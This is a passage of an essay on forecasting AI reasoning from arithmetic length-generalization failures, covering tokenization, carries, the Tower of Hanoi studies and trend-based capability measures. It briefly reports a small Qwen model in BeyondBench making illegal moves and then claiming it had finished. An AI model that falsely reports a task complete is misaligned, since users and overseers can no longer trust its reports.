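# What Arithmetic Length-Generalization Failures Reveal About Forecasting Reasoning Capabilities

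## How models are tested on numbers longer than they were trained on

Length generalization is a model's ability to solve longer versions of a task than those in its training data, such as 100-digit sums after training on sums of up to 20 digits. Language models have often lacked this ability. A model that adds five-digit numbers almost perfectly can fail on six-digit ones, although the procedure is the same. Researchers have since found several ways to make models succeed, and the best general systems now multiply numbers that few people would attempt by hand. This history interests forecasters because many predictions about AI start from something simple that current systems get wrong.

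### How a language model handles a sum

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a chunk of digits. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors, that Meta's Llama 3 turns a whole number of up to three digits into one token, while Alibaba's Qwen models make each digit a separate token. The number 457 is one token for Llama 3 and three for Qwen.

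The model generates text by next-token prediction. It scores every possible next token given the text so far, adds one to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher score. The model does arithmetic the same way, predicting the 8 that follows "457 + 368 =" as it would any other token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and in each layer, attention lets one position use information from other positions. In *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, Videla compares the state passed between layers to a shared scratchpad without named variables. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance. The small model in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) has six, so it gets six rounds of processing before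 the first digit of an answer appears, whether the numbers have two digits or fifty. It can get more rounds only by generating more tokens, for instance by writing out intermediate steps, which is called using a scratchpad or chain of thought.

A transformer also needs the order of its tokens, which position encoding supplies. An absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own label, while a relative encoding gives the distance between two tokens. The choice matters a good deal for long numbers. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model with absolute labels has to learn the rules of addition separately for every place, so training on five digits teaches it nothing about the sixth.

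### Adding in columns

School addition goes from right to left, one column at a time. For 457 + 368 = 825 the steps are these:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Every column in an addition problem follows the same rule. If a and b are the two digits and c is the incoming carry, the total is t = a + b + c. The digit to write is the remainder of t after division by 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if t is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. There are ten choices for a, ten for b and two for c, which makes 200 possible cases. A thousand-digit sum uses the same 200 cases as a two-digit one. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small model on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, which include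 all 200 cases. The model still failed on three-digit sums, so cases missing from its training data cannot explain the failure.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a system in which an ordinary program shows a small model one column at a time and hides everything else. Mohsenvand proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the model gets sums of every length exactly right if it is correct on a table of 242 rows. The table has more than 200 rows because a column may also contain a blank.

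An ordinary language model has no such helper and must find the columns itself. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) therefore split addition into two subtasks, picking out the right pair of digits and then adding them with the carry. The adding step is the same size however long the numbers are, but the digits to be paired get farther apart as the numbers get longer. If each digit is a token, the two units digits in "457+368" are four places apart, and in a sum of two n-digit numbers they are n + 1 places apart.

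The order of writing adds a further difficulty, because carries move from right to left but a model normally prints a number from left to right. For example, 457 + 542 = 999, but 457 + 543 = 1000. Raising the last digit of one number by 1 changes every digit of the answer and also its length. A model that writes the leading digit first must therefore work out all the carries before it writes anything.

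A model could get nearly every carry in random sums right without having the general procedure, by using only the three columns to the right of each carry. A column passes an incoming carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 digit pairs. A carry therefore has only about one chance in a thousand of depending on anything further to the right.

Writing the units digit first removes the problem. In this reversed format, 457 + 368 = 825 becomes 754 + 863 = 528. Lee and colleagues point out that each printed digit then depends on two input digits and one carry. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) likewise notes that, in ordinary order, information about carries has to move against the direction in which the model generates text. A scratchpad achieves something similar, since the model can write down each column's digit and carry, units first, and then copy out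 the answer.

### The standard experiment

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, defined length as the number of steps from a starting state to a final one. They plotted accuracy against length and shaded the range of lengths used in training. Studies of addition mostly measure length in digits, and their graphs look much the same.

Test problems inside the shaded part are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training problems. Problems beyond it are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training problems in a specified way, in this case length. In-distribution problems can still be new to the model. There are so many pairs of 40-digit numbers that a model trained on them will almost never see the same pair twice, so a high score on these problems cannot come from memorizing individual sums.

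In a typical test, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 30 million sums, with numbers of 1 to 40 digits. They then tested it on new sums with numbers of up to 100 digits, using 1,000 sums for each length. They scored it by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. With a weak method, accuracy stays near 100 percent up to the longest training length and then falls. Zhou and colleagues' best run was still above 98 percent at 100 digits.

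Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that answers 815 to 457 + 368 scores zero, although two of its three digits are correct. Its per-digit accuracy, the share of output digits that are correct, is 67 percent. Bolton and colleagues record errors both ways, while *Procedural Pretraining* reports accuracy by token. "Accuracy" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. In one of Shintani's tests, a model predicted a third of the characters correctly but got no complete answer right.

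The last thing to check is the number of training runs. Each run starts from random values set by a number called a seed, which can also set the order in which the model sees its examples. All ten of Zhou and colleagues' runs were perfect in-distribution, but their accuracy varied widely on longer sums. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of variation in transformers that reuse one block of layers many times. The best of ten runs shows that training can reach a solution, but the average is often more useful to a forecaster because it estimates how well the next run will do.

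| Study | Training sums | Longer test sums | Runs behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | up to 5 digits | 6 to 20 digits | average of 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 to 40 digits | up to 100 digits | best of 10 |
| Shintani | all 2-digit sums | 3 digits | average of 5 or 10 |
| Kuo and colleagues | binary, under 20 digits | 20 to 60 digits | average and spread |

Researchers chose arithmetic because each answer is either right or wrong, and a computer can easily check it. A short script can generate any number of problems, and the number of digits provides a natural scale of difficulty. People also know the steps of the procedure, so they can tell whether a model missed a carry or misplaced a column. Anil and colleagues had another motive that applies well beyond arithmetic. Long proofs and worked solutions are scarce in real data, so a model that could learn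 to handle them from short examples would be useful.

Random numbers are convenient for testing, but they seldom contain long chains of carries. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, handled random binary problems 100 times longer than its training examples, but later tests with long carries exposed failures. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) describe this case in *Differentiable Exact Learning* and therefore add numbers made of one repeated digit to their own tests.

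### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Most of the experiments above test whether a small model, trained from scratch on little besides arithmetic, extrapolates to longer numbers. The experimenter knows exactly which lengths the model has seen, so the results show clearly whether it does. But they apply to a training method, and to models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

Outsiders rarely know which sums a general language model saw in training, so a plot of its accuracy against number length shows how often it is right but cannot strictly show extrapolation. The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, written steps, tools and computing budget that the evaluator allows. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the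 numbers grew longer, except for a version of Google's Gemini that could run code.

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand tested newer models with a budget of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product of numbers up to 20 digits right, and every sum up to 100 digits. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model solved 180 problems in the error-free range, so its true error rate there is probably below 2 percent, though not necessarily zero.

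Despite its title, the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports an experiment on models of only 2 to 12 layers, which got less than 1 percent of four-digit multiplications right under standard training. That finding can be sound without showing how a leading commercial model would do on the same problems. Fixes found in small models may not carry over either. Ni's (2026) survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, concludes that design changes that work for models trained from scratch often cannot be applied to large models after their main training.

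Neither kind of result settles how arithmetic ability relates to reasoning in general. Ni distinguishes numeracy, the handling of numbers and quantities, from mathematical reasoning. People learn sums long before proofs, and Bie and colleagues find it surprising that AI systems can do well at advanced mathematics but badly at elementary arithmetic. This contrast is weaker when the two abilities are observed in different systems. Bolton and colleagues contrast the recent AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the unreliability of language models at arithmetic, but the models they tested are small ones that had no part in that proof. Those models got between 25 and 61 percent of short products right. To learn how calculation and reasoning are related, one would want to measure both in the same system.

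In his October 2023 essay *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they are trained on. In May 2025 an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), still found that only OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could multiply two seven-digit numbers. By June 2026 models from three companies got every product in the test right, up to nine digits by nine. Correct products do not prove that the models understand multiplication, but failure at it can no longer serve as evidence that they don't. Forecasters will eventually see the best models fail at another simple task in a way that looks just as fundamental. They will then have to decide how much weight to give the multiplication case when judging whether the new failure will last and what it implies about everything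 else the models might learn to do.

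## The skeptical view: failing on longer numbers shows imitation rather than reasoning

Skeptics give a failure of this kind a great deal of weight. They think that a model which multiplies three-digit numbers but fails on five-digit ones never learned to multiply, and that its correct answers come from resemblance to examples in its training data. A skeptical forecast goes one step further and infers from such a failure that the current kind of model will stay limited in general reasoning. The argument runs like this:

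1. Anyone who has a procedure can apply it to a problem of any length.
2. Language models fail on problems longer than those in their training data.
3. So the models have stored patterns and have not learned the procedure.
4. General reasoning needs procedures.
5. So more training of the same kind will not produce general reasoning.

The first premise concerns what people can do. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits. Deng said a high school student who had learned to multiply nine-digit numbers could easily multiply ten-digit ones.

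### Marcus on multiplication

Gary Marcus wrote his October 2023 essay in response to *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Yang, Ding and colleagues trained MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and reported almost 100 percent accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 4.3 percent.

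Marcus looked at the multiplication results separately. MathGLM had trained on 50 million arithmetic records, many of them worked out step by step, and it got 85.16 percent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43 percent for ChatGPT. But a pocket calculator would get 100 percent, and MathGLM's accuracy kept falling as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model was "generalizing by similarity", meaning that it did well on problems in or near its training set but never learned an algorithm. He thought some kind of hybrid might work. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made nearly the same argument in the early 1990s about English past tenses, where children seem to learn irregular verbs by similarity and regular ones by a rule.

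The falling accuracy is weaker evidence of imitation than Marcus took it to be. School multiplication of two five-digit numbers involves 25 single-digit products. A model that used this method, got each product right 99.4 percent of the time and made no other mistakes would score about 85 percent, and its score would also fall as the numbers got longer. One has to look at the mistakes to tell whether a model is using the method with occasional slips or only imitating it.

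### "Faith and Fate"

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate result is a point with arrows running to it from the values that produced it. For 7 × 49, the digits 7 and 9 lead to 63, which gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. The digits 7 and 4 lead to 28, the carry makes it 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. Longer numbers make the graph deeper, with longer chains of steps, and wider, with more values to keep track of at once. The study also covered logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbors.

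The multiplication scores are for models from early 2023. Two of them come from other accounts of the same work. The score with worked examples is from Dziri (2023), a summary also titled *Faith and fate*, and the GPT-3 score is from Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

| Model | Help given | Digits | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | none | 3 × 3 | 55% |
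| GPT-4 | none | 3 × 3 | 59% |
| GPT-4 | worked examples in the prompt | 3 × 3 | 92% |
| GPT-4 | none | 4 × 4 | 4% |
| GPT-3 | extra training on smaller problems | 4 × 3 | 2% |

For the last of these tests, Dziri and colleagues listed every multiplication up to three digits by three or four digits by two, about 1.8 million problems. They held back a fifth and trained GPT-3 on the rest. The model was nearly perfect on the held-back problems but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on written-out steps, and when they spent $50,000 on a much longer run to see whether the model would eventually generalize. Dziri told Quanta Magazine that if models were truly reasoning, "they should get the implicit algorithm." The high score on familiar sizes is poor evidence that the model learned an algorithm, since it had trained on four fifths of all the problems of those sizes.

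Some of the evidence for pattern matching is that models often got the ends of a product right and the middle wrong. One would expect this if they had learned shortcuts, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial computations in a test problem had appeared in training much more often when the model got the problem right. But this is a correlation, and the partial computations that recur most may simply be easier, for instance because they contain zeros.

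I find one further result harder to explain away.

When GPT-3 wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from the worked examples it was trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. If the model had computed its answers from those steps, the mistakes should normally have made the answers wrong.

Other errors in the study look more like those of a person calculating carelessly. Most wrong values deep in the graph came from correct steps applied to earlier wrong values, as happens when someone makes one mistake and then continues correctly.

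### The same argument about reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so results from 2023 might not apply to them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

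| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move a stack of disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | ferry actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
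| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of blocks | about 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Reasoning models stayed accurate on larger puzzles than ordinary models did, but the accuracy of both eventually fell to near zero. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt contained the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), placed the study in a line of argument that he traced back to his own 1998 paper and had not revised.

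The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a three-seat boat, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits, since at ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

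The first objection is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles from their revised version. The second does not explain the collapse, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens and the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen conceded that models fail well before the token limit and suggested that the models cut their answers short. The program is better evidence for Lawsen's side, because it shows that the models could state the procedure. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand.

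In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, although they asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long outputs. But in River Crossing, it had little trouble with two-seat boats, on which the models in Apple's study had collapsed, and it reliably moved 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. The hardest case was five pairs with three seats, which has very few valid solutions.

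The 100-pair puzzle takes nearly 200 crossings, but it can be solved by repeating one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. So a 2025 model could repeat a simple routine for almost as many moves as an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, which means that length alone did not cause its failure.

### Slips, rules and checking

The first premise treats having a procedure and carrying it out correctly as the same thing. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products. A person who got each product right 99.9 percent of the time would finish without a mistake in only about two attempts out of three, and hardly anyone could do the whole calculation mentally. We would still say that this person knows how to multiply. A model may likewise have learned a procedure that it executes unreliably.

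The second premise depends on how hard the tester has tried. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob (2023) taught GPT-4 the multiplication method step by step. The original title included "but not 4-digit multiplication", but Bob removed those words after realizing that the experiment had shown only that one prompt failed.

Skeptics answer that people know the rule and can check their work. Dziri grants that people use shortcuts too, but argues that people can tell when a shortcut is safe and that language models seem to lack this skill. In *BeyondBench* (2025), for example, a small Qwen model attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 127 moves. It played correctly up to move 22, broke a rule on move 23, kept making illegal moves, and reported at move 63 that it had finished.

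Checking for errors greatly changes how accuracy depends on the length of a problem. Dziri and colleagues proved that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. They note that this holds for any imperfect reasoner, including people. If each step also has a probability c of repairing an earlier error, the chance of success levels off at c/(c + ε). With one error per thousand steps and an even chance of repair at each step, it stays at about 99.8 percent however long the problem is. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was tiny, which was reasonable for models that wrote an answer straight through but is a poor assumption for a model that goes back over its work.

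The point at which a model first goes wrong can help distinguish random slips from a missing rule. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, because the ten smallest disks must reach the third peg before the eleventh can move. Someone following the rule would therefore make the same first hundred moves in both puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. This is not conclusive, because random slips vary from one attempt to the next, but a constant slip rate does not predict it, so the result favors the skeptical view, at least for that model.

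The fourth premise has the least evidence. None of these studies measured whether a model that executes long procedures badly also reasons badly on other tasks. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, around the time that reasoning models were failing at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Either Olympiad problems do not require long, exact execution, or a model can have the procedures they require without having the one for the Tower of Hanoi.

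The conclusion about training applies only to more training "of the same kind". Memorizing more examples is clearly hopeless, since each extra digit in one of the numbers multiplies the possible problems by ten. Dziri and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 on every multiplication up to five digits by five would take 9.1 billion examples and cost $12 million. In the University of Chicago experiment on small models, standard training failed no matter how long it ran, but a model taught by a different method to do the intermediate steps internally reached 100 percent accuracy. The failure there came from the training method, and later researchers also fixed length generalization in other ways.

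Theorists have also proved limits on transformers. Quanta Magazine reports that Binghui Peng and colleagues showed that a transformer of any given size cannot solve some problems that combine many facts once those problems are large enough. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers solve harder classes of problems, although Ye cautions that real models may not learn to do this through training. Because these limits rise as models get larger or write more steps, forecasters cannot use them to determine where progress will stop.

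### Mitchell and jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds a more cautious version of the view. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she accepts that AI systems do very well on advanced mathematics and asks why they still fail on simple, related problems. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones. Mitchell argues that this does not hold for AI, whose abilities are jagged, strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder to us.

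One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Adding the irrelevant remark that five of them were rather small made several models do much worse, although size doesn't affect the total. She objects to inferring a general ability from a high test score, but she doesn't conclude from this example that the models can't reason. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, a model may get the right answer for the wrong reason, and tests designed for people rely on the test-taker not having memorized much of the internet. She also doubts forecasts based on such scores. In a Santa Fe Institute article, *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she adds that cognitive scientists see intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks".

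To illustrate her concern in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9 percent of new scrambled boards. But when given a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried an impossible one. It had assigned its early mistakes a probability of over 97 percent. Only about one in three million boards is within 20 moves of completion, so a million random boards would contain fewer than one on average.

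The model failed on problems shorter than its training examples, which is hard to explain by accumulated errors. It had learned to imitate a solver on the range of boards it saw in training. It is less clear how far this applies to a general model, because such a model trains on easy and hard cases of many kinds of problems.

Jaggedness may not be permanent. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace it to abilities that shape human behavior but are hard to learn from behavior alone. One is metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, which is close to what skeptics mean by checking one's work. If they are right, a new source of training data may remedy the jaggedness.

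### What the view predicts

Marcus ended his 2023 essay by saying he would be satisfied by a way to learn "algebraic abstractions from data, reliably". Leading models now get 20-digit products right, and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so ordinary multiplication is no longer a good test of this. A better test would use a procedure that is new to the model, such as arithmetic with an invented rule for carrying. The tester would state the rule, give short examples, forbid outside tools and measure the model's error rate per step. The tester would then set problems ten times longer, with enough tokens for the model to write out and check every step.

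On the skeptical view, accuracy on long problems should fall far below what the error rate on short ones implies. Larger models with more training of the same kind should fail at greater lengths, but they should still fail in this way, even if they are skilled at proofs or programming. The view would be wrong if a model trained by current methods kept its error rate per step roughly constant as problems got longer, on several such procedures. The procedures and lengths have to be fixed before the test, because a skeptic could otherwise reply that the model must have seen something similar in training.

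## The trend-based view: single failures pass and aggregate progress continues

Other forecasters would give the result of such a test little weight. They have watched AI systems fail at one simple task after another and later succeed, and they expect the next failure to go the same way. A trend-based forecast extends some aggregate measure of performance and largely ignores single failures. The argument for it runs like this:

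1. Critics have called many failures of AI systems fundamental, and later systems overcame them.
2. Aggregate measures of ability rose steadily in the meantime.
3. Nobody could reliably say in advance which fix would come, but some fix came.
4. So a forecaster should extend the aggregate and discount the single failure.

### A list that a critic wrote

In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued for the first premise using examples that Gary Marcus had published. Marcus had shown in January 2020 that GPT-2 could not sensibly finish simple sentences. In one prompt, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and the model gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine such prompts on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It also scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3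 had failed. A 2023 forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 passed all 15. Multiplication also improved, from GPT-4's 4 percent on four-digit numbers in 2023 to error-free 20-digit products in 2026.

Alexander described this as a cycle. A critic finds trivial tasks that a new system fails and says they require true intelligence, a bigger system then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He acknowledged that this cycle need not lead to human intelligence, since someone could keep patching ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without ever producing it. Marcus might therefore be right that language models need a scientific revolution, but Alexander thought Marcus's examples could not show it.

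In a follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. A five-year-old's brain has the same parts as an adult's but performs less well. One child is weak evidence, but the comparison shows that silly answers to these questions need not come from a missing component.

Alexander mostly expected larger models to fix the mistakes, but he gave only a 40 percent chance that human-level general AI would arrive without another paradigm shift. Much of the later progress did come from a new kind of model, the reasoning models first released in September 2024. The third premise matters because a forecaster can be right that a failure will pass but wrong about what will fix it.

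### What exactly gets extended

| Measure | Vertical axis | What a forecaster extends | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | percentage of questions right | an S-shaped curve | the unsolved questions yield to the same kind of progress as the solved ones |
| Composite index | capability units with an arbitrary zero | a straight line | one number can summarize a model's abilities |
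| Time horizon | human working time, on a logarithmic scale | a straight line, meaning a constant doubling time | tasks that take people longer are harder for models too |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Its score cannot pass 100 percent, so forecasters cannot extend it in a straight line for long, but they can extend the trend in the odds of a right answer. If a model starts at 2 percent and the odds double every six months, the scores run 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72 and 84 percent. Someone who saw only the first step might think models were decades from solving the benchmark, yet they would solve most of it within four years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a version of this mistake as one reason for forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress.

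A composite index combines many benchmarks, so that it can keep rising after models have solved the easier ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fixes the scale with a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. On a benchmark of difficulty 2.65 with the same α, the same gain in capability would raise the score from 26 to 50 percent.

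Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They say that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

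METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the measure is becoming harder to extend because METR has few tasks long enough to separate the best models, and for many of those it has only guessed how long people would take.

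Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that very long tasks pose a distinct kind of difficulty. A month-long software project may be a bundle of shorter tasks, much as a hundred-question school test is a hundred half-minute tasks. If so, a model that reliably handles two weeks of work might handle projects of any size, and further doublings in task length would mean little. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

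A single failure barely changes any of these measures. Failure at long multiplication would affect the composite index only if one of the 38 benchmarks tested it, and then only in proportion to its share of the questions.

### How sudden advances add up to a smooth line

An aggregate can rise steadily even if every ability in it arrives suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose that skills have relative frequencies of 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, and that a missing skill causes errors in proportion to its frequency. After the model has learned n skills, the remaining errors add up to about 1/n. With 100 skills learned, the next one removes about 1/10,000, which is 1 percent of the remaining errors and too little to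 notice in the total. The remaining errors halve each time the number of skills doubles, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer to add two three-digit numbers and tracked its loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The average loss curve did not show when the model learned to carry. They then separated the loss by answer digit and by the direction in which training was moving the model's parameters, and found groups of digits whose loss changed abruptly together. In one group, 97 percent of the digits needed a carry. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves instead, at most about half of the digits in any group needed one.

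*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that a sudden improvement on a task may come from several partial skills rather than a single reusable one.

These results concern the training of one model. Progress across an industry is smooth only under similar conditions, when advances are numerous, small compared with the total, and spread out in time. An advance that helps with almost everything at once will change the slope of the trend, as reasoning models did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index of this kind, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

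### What a failed prompt shows

Each failure that skeptics cite comes from a particular prompt. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made an early version of this point in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen thought GPT-3's benchmark results, especially in arithmetic and common sense, were "sabotaged by bad prompts & data tokenization problems". GPT-3 split long numbers into uneven chunks of digits, and its arithmetic improved a good deal when users added commas to the numbers. The July 2020 blog post *GPT-3* argued that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

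One of Marcus's prompts began "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess at what comes next. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

A single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with the ability still fails on half of all reasonable prompts, while a model without it fails on all of them. An evaluator who starts at 50 percent should lower the probability that the model has the ability to 33 percent after one failure, and to 0.1 percent after ten independent failures. Repeated failures can therefore be strong evidence that the ability is absent, although ten variations on the same bad format are not independent. The Apple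 finding that models failed the Tower of Hanoi even with the algorithm in the prompt is much better evidence than one badly completed sentence.

Rewording a prompt can also make a model look more capable than it is. Alexander's prompt about keys left in a pub produced a clearly right answer only on the third wording, and a tester who stops at the first success may mistake luck for ability. Arithmetic largely avoids this problem because no model gets a 20-digit product right by chance.

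Branwen also explained why a genuine failure at arithmetic might be temporary. A network can memorize a few sums more easily than it can learn to add, but it cannot memorize them all. With enough varied data, the simplest way to predict sums is to add. This argument is convincing for sums of the lengths seen in training but incomplete for longer ones, because a method that works only up to the longest training example predicts the training data as well as the general rule does.

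### Are the overcome failures a fair sample?

Marcus's examples were short, public and easy to grade, so developers could work on them. A model's judgment about which research project deserves a year of work is hard to score, and critics seldom list failures of that kind. The record of failures that models have overcome would look impressive even if most of these hard-to-score failures remained.

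A simpler worry is that the examples were in the training data. One commenter on the GPT-4 post suspected OpenAI of including them deliberately. Another had reworded a couple and found that the model did just as well, and Alexander had earlier checked each of his prompts against a similar one. These checks were small, but they are evidence against simple memorization.

The better reply is that Marcus chose the examples himself before anyone had fixed them, so Alexander could not pick only the failures that were later fixed. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who believes a class of problems will stay hard should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep failing.

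A forecaster can treat a failure's fame as a reason to expect a fix, since famous failures attract effort. But the record of such fixes is poor evidence of how close models are to general reasoning, because it leaves out the failures that nobody tries to fix.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models kept improving but saw no sign that they had come to understand the world. He offered to bet that he and a colleague would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same, so new failures cannot settle their dispute.

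### When the inputs slow down

A trend can end when whatever drives it runs out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as depending on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. Since the time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

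growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

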